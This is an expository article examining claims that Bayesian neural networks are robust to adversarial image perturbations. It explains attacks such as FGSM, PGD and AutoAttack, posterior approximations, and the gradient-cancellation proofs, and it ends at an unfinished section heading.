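# Are Bayesian Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Examples?

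## Adversarial examples, Bayesian neural networks and the claims made for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, an attacker shifts each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly misclassifies the altered one, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and researchers have since developed many attacks and defences.

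A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, whereas an ordinary network has a single fixed value for each weight. To classify an input, a BNN averages the predictions of many networks drawn from that distribution. If those networks disagree, the user has a reason to doubt the answer. From about 2017, several groups claimed that this averaging, or the BNN's uncertainty estimate, protects against adversarial examples. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found that later researchers had begun to treat this protection as common knowledge, and set out to refute the claim.

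### Attacks and how to measure them

Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class probabilities that a classifier outputs on input $x$, $y$ for the true class, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the probability on the true class falls. (The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of that probability.) The attacker wants the perturbation $\eta$ that does the most damage within a budget:

$$\eta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\hat{y}(x+\eta),\, y)$$

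Here $\|\eta\|_\infty$, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any one pixel, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius. All pixels can change at the same time, each by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction, and the resulting inputs form the ε-ball around $x$. If the classifier misclassifies $x+\eta^{*}$, then $x+\eta^{*}$ is an adversarial example.

The attacker doesn't need to find the maximum. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count any valid input in the ball as adversarial if the classifier puts it in the wrong class. Maximisation is only a way to search for such an input. Nobody can solve it exactly for networks of practical size, so a search may fail because it was poor, even if an adversarial example exists. Much of the dispute over Bayesian robustness is about whether failed attacks reflect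 robust networks or poor searches.

Why should such small changes matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer for linear models. A linear classifier scores an input by the product $w^\top x$. If the attacker moves each of $n$ pixels by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The change per pixel stays tiny while the total grows with the number of pixels. Take a 28 × 28 image (784 pixels), an average weight of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$: the score moves by about 7.8, which would take a logistic classifier from 99% confidence in the right class to about 4%. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, and turned it into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

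$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\hat{y}(x), y)\right)$$

This takes one step, of the largest size the budget allows, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For a linear model the step is optimal. For a deep network the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the ball, and that is the reason for projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and looks again after each:

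$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\hat{y}(x^{t}), y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips each pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started the search from a random point in the $\epsilon$-ball and made PGD the standard test.

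Both methods assume a white-box attacker, one who knows the whole model. For a BNN, the attacker knows the distribution over weights and can draw samples from it. The attacker should then follow the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction, but several early tests got this wrong.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated radius. It is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because a better attack can lower it but never raise it. Mądry and his colleagues reported 56.1% for one of their networks under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

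The radius matters just as much. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the conventional radius is $\epsilon = 0.3$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it is 8/255, eight of the 255 steps in an 8-bit colour channel. The MNIST radius is large enough for a person to see the change, but the digits stay legible because they are almost pure black and white. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that the test loses its meaning above 0.5, because the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey.

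The defence that has lasted is adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network the right answers on them. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one problem nested in another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

PGD handles the inner maximum, and ordinary gradient descent on the perturbed inputs handles the outer minimum over the weights $\theta$. The adversarial examples have to be regenerated each time because the weights have changed and the old attacks no longer fit them. Adversarial training became the baseline for empirical defences (those supported by test results rather than proofs) because stronger attacks broke most of the alternatives. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still describes it as the most widely studied and benchmarked family. In April 2026,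 the best robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, was 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The network that achieved it was adversarially trained and also classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinary network scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack.

That baseline reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found an average loss of about 7.6 percentage points across the CIFAR-10 models at this radius, compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. The baseline's robust accuracy may have a ceiling well below 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which produced the 73.71% model, people also failed to classify many of the images the network got wrong.

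Those robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a suite that Croce and Hein built because evaluations with plain PGD repeatedly overestimated the robustness of weak defences. PGD has a fixed step size that someone must tune. Also, when a network puts almost all its probability on one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. This is a form of gradient masking, in which gradients are too small or misleading to guide an attack even though adversarial examples exist. In one demonstration, Croce and Hein made PGD effective again by dividing a defended network's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions.

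AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one of them using a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, is a white-box method that searches for small perturbations, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models.

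Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and a result on the RobustBench leaderboard supports that view. One entry, MeanSparse, has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone, which would rank it first, but an attack adapted to its design lowers that to 73.10%. RobustBench accepts only models without randomness, so a BNN that draws new weights for every prediction could not enter.

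### Priors, posteriors and the averaged prediction

Bayesian training starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before anyone has looked at the data. A common choice is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. (As the layers widen, this prior over weights turns into a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.) The likelihood $p(D|w)$ measures how well a network with weights $w$ fits the training data $D$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior, the distribution over weights after taking the data into account:

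$$p(w|D) \propto p(D|w)\,p(w)$$

The BNN's output on a new input $x$ is the posterior predictive mean, the class probabilities averaged over the posterior. Nobody can do that integral exactly for a neural network, so in practice it becomes an average over $M$ sampled networks:

$$p(y|x,D) = \int p(y|x,w)\,p(w|D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y|x,w_i), \qquad w_i \sim p(w|D)$$

Ordinary training amounts to replacing the posterior with a single point at its peak. Once the $M$ samples are fixed, the average of their predictions is a larger deterministic classifier with its own gradient, and an attacker can treat it as one.

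### Four ways to approximate the posterior

Nearly all claims about Bayesian neural networks are about approximations to them. Four approximations matter most here, and they differ greatly in which features of the true posterior they preserve.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the exact posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose low ground is the region of high posterior probability. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, simulates its path in small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. In the long run the accepted positions are samples from the exact posterior. HMC takes a great deal of computation because every small step needs a gradient over the whole training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues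 (2021) needed 512 of Google's TPU chips to run it on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, and they estimated that a single sample can take up to tens of thousands of passes through the data. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Any actual run is also finite, so its samples may not match the exact posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reports that separate HMC chains for the kind of network Izmailov and colleagues used agreed on 90% of predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set, but on under 60% for some other datasets. Attacked images are also unlike the training data, so results on them call for some care even with HMC, the gold standard.

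Mean-field variational inference (VI) gives up on sampling the posterior and fits a simple distribution $q(w)$ to it, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D|w)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\right)$$

where the first term rewards fit to the data and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. The method stores two numbers per weight in place of one and learns from small batches of data, so it scales to large networks. What it loses is any correlation between weights and, since a Gaussian has one peak, all but one region of a posterior that has many. Izmailov and colleagues found its predictions further from those of HMC than the predictions of a deep ensemble, which is simply several ordinary networks trained from different starting points.

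Monte Carlo dropout takes even less compute. Dropout is a common training technique that switches units off at random. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and averages many passes with different units missing. This can be interpreted as variational inference with a very restricted family of distributions, in which each sample is the trained network with some of its units deleted. The method needs no more training than an ordinary network and scales as far, which is why so much of the early work on uncertainty and attacks used it.

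A prior over a network's weights is hard to interpret, so function-space variational inference compares the approximate posterior with the prior through the distributions they give over the network's outputs, in practice at a finite set of chosen inputs. It otherwise keeps the structure of the variational objective. Feng and colleagues ran it on an 18-layer residual network and described it as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates in computer vision. One of them, Rudner, helped develop the method, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

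### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

A BNN can be unsure for two different reasons. The input may be ambiguous, so that every plausible network hedges. Or the data may not have settled which network is right, so that plausible networks give confident and contradictory answers. The second kind is epistemic uncertainty, and an ordinary network has no way to express it. The standard measure uses entropy, $\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely (in units of nats, because of the natural logarithm):

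$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\left(\mathbb{E}_{w}[p(y|x,w)]\right)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\mathcal{H}(p(y|x,w))\right]}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The data uncertainty is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The difference between them is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much one would learn about the label by being told which network is the right one.

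Suppose there are two classes, and three sampled networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to the true class. The mean probability is 0.6, which gives an entropy of 0.673 nats. The networks' own entropies are 0.325, 0.500 and 0.325, which average 0.384. The epistemic part of the uncertainty is the difference, 0.289. The table compares this case with two others.

| Probability each network gives the true class | Mean | Total | Data part | Epistemic part |
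|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.384 | 0.289 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same averaged prediction and the same total uncertainty, and differ only in how that total is split. The last row is more worrying because every network is wrong in the same way, so the epistemic part is zero and the total is less than half what it was in the first two. An attacker who can push all the sampled networks to the same wrong prediction can cause an error that the uncertainty doesn't reveal.

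### The four claims

Several claims about Bayesian robustness are easy to confuse. They need different evidence, and some can be true while others are false.

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that, for a very wide network with unlimited data and complete training, the input gradients of the individual networks cancel when averaged over the posterior. FGSM and PGD would then have no direction to follow. The result applies to an idealised limit, and it concerns the gradients attackers usually use to find adversarial examples, not whether such examples exist.

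The practical claim is that real, finite BNNs keep their accuracy under attack. Carbone and colleagues also reported this, for networks trained with HMC and VI on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Feng and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues had already given a reason for doubt in 2014, when they listed model averaging among the generic techniques that do not make a network much less vulnerable. Papers continue to report robustness figures for BNNs. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares priors on a small breast-cancer dataset by applying FGSM to each of 100 posterior samples. Because this is a one-step attack on the separate networks, it is weak evidence of how the averaged prediction would fare against a determined attacker.

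A weaker claim is that a BNN's uncertainty can reveal adversarial inputs. The BNN may still misclassify them, but if its uncertainty rises, the system can refuse to answer or pass the case to a person. Uncertainty is expected to rise because an adversarial image lies away from the training data, where the networks sampled from the posterior agree. This claim could hold even if the previous one fails, and testing it means checking whether an attacker can cause an error while keeping the uncertainty low.

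The last claim is that adversarial training works better on a distribution over weights than on a single set. It does not depend on BNNs being inherently robust. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) compares new training schemes for variational BNNs with standard adversarial training and with an undefended BNN on MNIST. Beating the undefended BNN would not show that the Bayesian weights help, because adversarial training also helps ordinary networks. Isolating their effect requires a comparison with an ordinary network given the same adversarial training and a similar amount of computation.

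## Why input gradients cancel in the infinitely wide, large-data limit

An image of 784 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Nearly every point in that space looks like static, and images of handwritten digits fill only a thin part of it. Researchers usually assume that the set on which the data lie, called the data manifold, has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Training determines a network's outputs on the manifold but leaves its behaviour off the manifold largely unconstrained. Networks sampled from a posterior therefore agree about digits but can disagree about how the output changes when an input leaves the manifold. If these disagreements balance, the input gradients pointing off the manifold average to zero.

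Carbone and colleagues made this into a theorem. For almost every input $x$ on the data manifold,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w|D)}\left[\nabla_x L(x,w)\right] = 0$$

where $L(x,w)$ is the loss of the single network with weights $w$. Besides unlimited width, data and training, the theorem assumes a manifold that is smooth almost everywhere and an uninformative prior, meaning one that gives every setting of the weights the same density. Two years later the same six researchers extended the theory and replaced its weakest step with a proof. That version is Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*.

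### A perfect network is flat along the data

The argument borrows earlier results about training very wide networks. As the number of hidden units grows, the loss becomes a convex function of the distribution of the weights, so gradient descent has no poor local minimum to get stuck in. With unlimited data it reaches zero loss at every point of the manifold, including points that were never in a training set. (Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of data at each step, gets there too, provided every batch contains new examples.)

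If the loss is zero everywhere on the data manifold, it doesn't change as an input moves along the manifold, so any nonzero gradient must be orthogonal to the manifold.

If the manifold filled the whole ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$, a perfect network would have zero loss on every input within the attacker's reach, and no attack could succeed. A perfect network can therefore be vulnerable at $x$ only if the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space near $x$. This condition isn't sufficient, because a network may be safe at many points of a lower-dimensional manifold.

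It matters which gradient one means here. Both papers treat the orthogonal gradient of the loss as generally non-zero for a single perfect network. For a differentiable loss that can't be right. The loss is never negative, so a point where it equals zero is a minimum, and at a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, including those that leave the manifold. With squared error the chain rule makes this visible:

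$$\nabla_x L = 2\,(f(x,w) - y)\,\nabla_x f(x,w)$$

On a perfect fit the first factor is zero, but the gradient of the network's output, $\nabla_x f$, can still be large. A network whose output changes steeply off the data manifold is easy to fool, because a small step away from the data moves the loss off its minimum. The proofs in the later paper are about the output gradient, and the rest of this section follows them.

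A published review of Carbone and colleagues' paper gives a shorter argument that uses the same fact. With enough data, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that the posterior of a model of fixed size approaches a narrow Gaussian around the best-fitting weights. The average loss gradient then approaches the loss gradient of the single best network, which is zero if that network predicts perfectly. The difference between the two gradients shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training points. In this argument, the gradient disappears because every sampled network is close to a perfect one, not because gradients from different networks cancel.

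In their reply, published by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, the researchers agreed this was simpler but did not adopt it. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem assumes that a model of fixed size can represent the target function, but they wanted the model to grow with the data, and they did not know under what conditions the theorem would carry over.

### Every network has a partner with the opposite slope

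The next step, which shows how freely the orthogonal slope can vary, comes from work on explaining classifiers' predictions. One common method uses the gradient of the output with respect to the input to identify which features mattered. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proved that someone can manipulate such explanations almost arbitrarily without changing any prediction on real data.

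Their example is a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income, so the score depends mostly on gender. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which always equals 0.4 times income. Because $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. But the gradient becomes $(0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000)$, which makes gender look negligible.

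The bank could just as well have subtracted 1,000 times the same quantity, which gives the gradient $(0.9,\ -399.9,\ 1000)$. The two classifiers agree on every real applicant. But for an impossible applicant whose tax figure is too high by 0.01, one score falls by 10 and the other rises by 10, so each classifier alone is extremely vulnerable to an attacker who can alter the tax field. The average of the two scores has the original weights, so the false figure doesn't change it.

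The general statement is an extension lemma. Take any smooth function $f$ on a smooth manifold of dimension $k$ inside a space of dimension $d$. Then there is a smooth function $F$ on the whole space that equals $f$ on the manifold and has the gradient

$$\nabla F(x) = \left(\nabla_1 f(x), \dots, \nabla_k f(x),\ v_{k+1}(x), \dots, v_d(x)\right)$$

in coordinates whose first $k$ directions run along the manifold. The data fix the first $k$ components. The remaining $d-k$ are free, apart from the technical condition that they form the gradient of some function. Anders and colleagues showed that the manipulated gradient can match any suitably scaled target to within a mean squared error of $k/d$, which is tiny when the manifold is thin.

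Bortolussi and colleagues apply the lemma to an orthogonal gradient $v$ and to $-v$, which gives two functions that agree on all the data but slope in opposite directions off it. By a universal approximation theorem, a wide enough network with a smooth, bounded, non-constant activation can match both any smooth function and its gradient to any accuracy on a bounded region. So for every orthogonal gradient $v$, there are two sets of weights that fit the data equally well, one with gradient $v$ and one with $-v$.

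The 2020 paper reached the same conclusion with a more local argument. It started from a trained network and added a small bump that is zero on the data manifold and outside a ball around the attacked point, and that reverses the slope at that point. The resulting partner network depends on the point, so a network that reverses the slope at one image need not reverse it at another.

### What the 2020 proof left open

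The slopes average to exactly zero when the posterior puts as much probability on each slope as on its reverse. It is not enough for every network to have a partner with the opposite slope. If three settings of the weights give slope $+1$, one gives slope $-1$, and all four are equally probable, every network has such a partner but the average slope is 0.5.

Carbone and colleagues argued that the orthogonal gradient is zero in expectation. Two networks that agree on the data have the same likelihood, and under an uninformative prior they also have the same prior density, so their posterior densities are equal. A reviewer objected that the proof seemed incomplete because it had not shown that the expectation is zero. Carbone and colleagues replied by repeating the argument from equal densities. But as the four-network example shows, equal density for each pair does not determine how many networks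 share each slope.

Two years later, Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledged that in their earlier paper they had proved only that each input gradient has an opposite, and had conjectured from this that the gradients cancel. They added that averaging over an arbitrary distribution of weights is not enough, because each gradient and its opposite must have the same measure.

An uninformative prior is an idealisation, because no proper probability distribution gives equal density to every real number. The researchers' NeurIPS reply describes it as the limit of a Gaussian as its variance goes to infinity. The experiments used Gaussian priors with variance 1, and the gradients behaved similarly with variances up to 10.

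### Wide Bayesian networks become Gaussian processes

The later paper gets the missing symmetry from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, defined completely by a mean function and a kernel $K(x,x')$. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, so when $K(x,x')$ is large, learning the value at $x'$ gives a lot of information about the value at $x$.

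Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a Bayesian network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer widens. The output sums each hidden unit's activation times a random weight. If the weights are independent and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of units, the sum neither vanishes nor explodes as units are added, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that this requires weights with finite variance. *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) extended the result to networks with several hidden layers, and observed that finite networks in the literature may already be very close to the limit. Real networks keep some dependence between their units, which can change both the effective kernel and how well the uncertainty is calibrated, according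 to *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026).

All of this concerns the prior, but an attacker targets predictions made with the posterior. In *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved that if the prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process, the exact posterior converges to the posterior of that process, as long as the likelihood is a continuous, bounded function of the network's outputs. The usual likelihoods for regression and classification meet this condition.

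They also tested the convergence to the Gaussian process with a method that gives exact samples, though only on tiny problems. They drew two million networks from the prior at each of four widths and kept each one with a probability proportional to how well it fitted a small dataset. This left 3,187 networks at width 1 and 8,596 at width 1,000. As the three hidden layers widened, the mean and covariance of the remaining networks approached those of the Gaussian process.

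Hron and colleagues prove weak convergence, which guarantees that averages of bounded continuous functions converge. They warn that this alone does not guarantee that the predictive mean converges, which also requires a condition on averages under the prior. The cancellation theorem concerns the average of a gradient, which needs at least as much care.

### The proof for linear subspaces

Assume now that the data lie in a linear subspace, a flat sheet through the origin such as a line or a plane. For a regression problem with training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$, targets $y$ and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of kernels:

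$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = \left(K(X,X) + \sigma^2 I\right)^{-1} y$$

Here $K(X,X)$ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. The weights $\alpha_i$ don't depend on $x$, so the slope of the mean in a direction $v$ involves only the slopes of the kernels:

$$v \cdot \nabla m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i \; v \cdot \nabla_x K(x,x_i)$$

Let $v$ be orthogonal to the subspace. Since $x$ and every $x_i$ lie in the subspace, $v \cdot x = 0$ and $v \cdot x_i = 0$. For a kernel that depends on the dot product, $K(x,x_i) = g(x \cdot x_i)$, the chain rule gives

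$$v \cdot \nabla_x K(x,x_i) = g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0$$

For a kernel that depends on the squared distance, $K(x,x_i) = g(\|x-x_i\|^2)$, it gives

$$v \cdot \nabla_x K(x,x_i) = 2\,g'(\|x-x_i\|^2)\; v \cdot (x - x_i) = 0$$

(The paper also states the theorem for distances built from powers other than the square. The proof doesn't carry over to those in general, because $v$ is orthogonal to $x-x_i$ but not to the vector of its cubed components, for instance.)

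The kernel of a wide fully connected network is a little more complicated. It depends on the lengths of both inputs as well as on their dot product, so $K(x,x_i) = g(x\cdot x,\ x \cdot x_i,\ x_i \cdot x_i)$, and

$$v \cdot \nabla_x K(x,x_i) = 2\,(v \cdot x)\,\partial_1 g + (v \cdot x_i)\,\partial_2 g = 0$$

where $\partial_1 g$ and $\partial_2 g$ are the derivatives of $g$ in its first two arguments. Every term in the sum is zero, so the mean has no orthogonal slope at any point of the subspace.

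For classification, the posterior is no longer Gaussian, but its mean is still a sum of kernels with weights that don't depend on $x$, so the same calculation works for the raw score before it is converted to a probability.

The result holds for any number of training points, whereas the 2020 theorem needed unlimited data. With few data, the gradient along the subspace need not be zero, so an attacker can follow it, but only towards other inputs of the kind the data contain. The result also replaces the uninformative prior with independent Gaussian priors, but it requires the data to lie in a linear subspace, while the 2020 theorem allowed any smooth manifold. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds, because for many kernels only nearby training points influence a prediction, and a curved surface is nearly flat close up. This is reasonable, but they don't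 prove it.

The last step transfers the result from the Gaussian process to the network. For this, the paper cites the convergence of the posterior and assumes that taking the orthogonal gradient is a bounded operation. The assumption matters because weak convergence alone doesn't guarantee that the mean converges, let alone its derivative.

### A reflection argument that works at any width

For fully connected networks, a reflection argument avoids this difficulty. Let $R$ be the reflection that keeps the part of $x$ inside the subspace and reverses the part orthogonal to it. The first layer computes $Wx$ plus a bias, so replacing $x$ with $Rx$ has the same effect as replacing $W$ with $WR$. If every first-layer weight has the same zero-mean Gaussian prior, $W$ and $WR$ have equal prior density. The training inputs lie in the subspace, so $R$ leaves them unchanged, and the networks with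 $W$ and $WR$ fit the data equally well. Replacing $W$ with $WR$ also preserves volume in weight space.

The exact posterior is therefore symmetric under the reflection, which is the equal-measure condition that the 2020 proof lacked. The averaged prediction is the same at $Rx$ and $x$, and a smooth function with that symmetry has zero slope perpendicular to the subspace at every point on it. The same holds for the averaged class probabilities and the averaged loss. The argument requires the exact posterior and a linear subspace, but not infinite width.

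Suppose one corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The weights attached to it never affect a prediction on the training data, so they keep their prior distribution. Each sampled network therefore responds arbitrarily when that pixel is lit, and the responses average to zero. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) describes the same effect for any linear dependence among the inputs, with the posterior matching the prior along such directions. The paper treats this as a defect and proposes a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the data don't vary. Each sampled network is then nearly flat in those directions, so a flat average no longer depends on steep slopes cancelling.

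Carbone and colleagues thought the posterior was probably not the only distribution over networks with this property. But they expected bootstrap ensembles, which train each network on a resampled dataset, to fail because resampling varies the networks along the manifold and not across it. Random starting weights do vary the networks across it. When the data lie in a linear subspace, plain gradient descent never changes the part of the first-layer weights orthogonal to the data. That part stays at its random starting value, so an average over many independent starts also has zero orthogonal slope. But on MNIST, the researchers found that an ensemble of 100 ordinary networks resisted attack no better than a single network. Their BNN scored much better in the same test, probably because of something other than this symmetry.

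### An example with two data points

A small example, constructed here for illustration and found in neither paper, shows how an average can be flat while its members are steep. Inputs have two coordinates. The input $(-1,0)$ has the label $-1$ and the input $(1,0)$ has the label $+1$, so the data lie on the horizontal axis and the vertical direction is orthogonal to them. The model is a Gaussian process with zero mean, no observation noise and the squared-exponential kernel of length 1:

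$$K(x,x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|x-x'\|^2\right)$$

The two training inputs are a distance of 2 apart, so their covariance is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. Solving for the weights gives $\alpha = \pm 1/(1-e^{-2}) \approx \pm 1.157$, and the posterior mean at a point $(a,b)$ is

$$m(a,b) = 1.157\; e^{-b^2/2}\left[e^{-(a-1)^2/2} - e^{-(a+1)^2/2}\right]$$

At $(0.5, 0)$ the bracket is $0.882 - 0.325 = 0.558$ and the mean is about 0.645, so the model assigns the point to the positive class. The vertical slope is $-b \cdot m(a,b)$, which is zero because $b = 0$.

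Individual functions drawn from the posterior, unlike their mean, usually slope vertically. Before any data is observed, the vertical slope of a random function from this process has variance 1. The two observations are uncorrelated with that slope, for the same reason that the kernel derivative was zero in the proof, so the variance is still 1 afterwards. A typical posterior function therefore rises or falls vertically at a rate of about 1, which is steep next to a mean of 0.645. An attacker who targets one sampled function can usually do damage by moving the input in whichever vertical direction lowers that function.

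| Point | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Sampled functions with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\ 0)$ | 0.645 | 0.42 | 6% |
| $(0.5,\ 1)$ | 0.391 | 0.84 | 32% |

Moving up by 1 multiplies the mean by $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.607$ and increases the share of sampled functions that give the wrong answer fivefold. Moving further shrinks the mean towards zero but never changes its sign, because the factor for a move of $b$, $e^{-b^2/2}$, is always positive.

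The mean does slope along the data, with a horizontal slope of about 1.07 at $(0.5, 0)$. An attacker who moves left from there reaches a mean of zero at $(0, 0)$, halfway between the two training points. Any sensible model must change its answer somewhere between a negative example and a positive one, so this is not an adversarial example.

### The measured gradients

Both papers also measured gradients in finite networks. In the simplest test, Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on a quadratic target function, using inputs whose two coordinates were always equal, so the data lay on a line. They used HMC for the Bayesian networks and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for the ordinary ones, then measured the orthogonal slope of the prediction at 70 points on the line. The table gives the average slope for three assumed levels of observation noise.

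| Hidden units | HMC, noise 0.4 | HMC, noise 0.25 | HMC, noise 0.1 | One SGD network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.056 | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0.434 |
| 64 | 0.061 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.261 |
| 512 | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.123 |

The slope along the line stayed between 1.20 and 1.33 for every HMC network, so these networks had learned the function and were nearly flat only across the line. The orthogonal slopes fell as the layer widened, except that the average rose slightly from 16 units to 64 at the highest noise level. At 512 units, the SGD network's orthogonal slope was 2.6 to 9 times those of the HMC networks.

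The researchers interpret the trend with width as convergence towards the infinite limit, but the reflection argument suggests another explanation. The line passes through the origin, so if the prior treats both inputs alike, the exact posterior has zero average orthogonal slope at 16 units as well as at 512. The leftover slopes would then come from the sampling, either because the chains produced too few samples or because they explored the posterior unevenly. The comparison with SGD also compares an average of many networks with a single network. The proper control would be an average over many SGD networks, which the table doesn't include.

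For classification, Carbone and colleagues began with half-moons, a synthetic two-dimensional dataset of two interlocking crescents, for which they could generate as much data as they liked. They trained networks by HMC with 32 to 512 units per layer and 5,000 to 15,000 training points, and discarded those with test accuracy of 80% or less. They then averaged the loss gradient over 250 posterior samples at each of 100 test points. The averaged gradient shrank as the networks and datasets grew, which is the trend the theory predicts.

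MNIST and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing) are harder tests because nobody knows their manifolds. For these, the researchers trained one network with HMC and another with variational inference. The HMC network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and about 1.8 million weights. It reached about 95% test accuracy on MNIST and 89% on Fashion MNIST, while the variational network reached 95% and 92%.

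They then took 1,000 test images from each dataset and computed all 784 components of the loss gradient for each image, averaged over increasing numbers of posterior samples. A single sampled network had gradients far from zero. The averaged components shrank as samples were added and settled around zero by about 100 samples. They shrank faster for HMC than for variational inference, which the researchers attribute to variational inference's cruder approximation of the posterior. The later paper measured the overall size of the gradient on 250 test images per dataset and found the same decline, again faster for HMC.

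This is decent evidence that the gradients of sampled networks point in different directions, but weaker evidence that their average is zero. If $n$ independent vectors have no common direction, their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 samples would cut a typical component to about a tenth of its size in one network. A small common gradient could be hard to detect within that decline, but it would still matter to an attacker because FGSM uses only the sign of each component. Both papers acknowledge that a tiny gradient with informative signs could guide a successful attack.

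## What the cancellation result does not show

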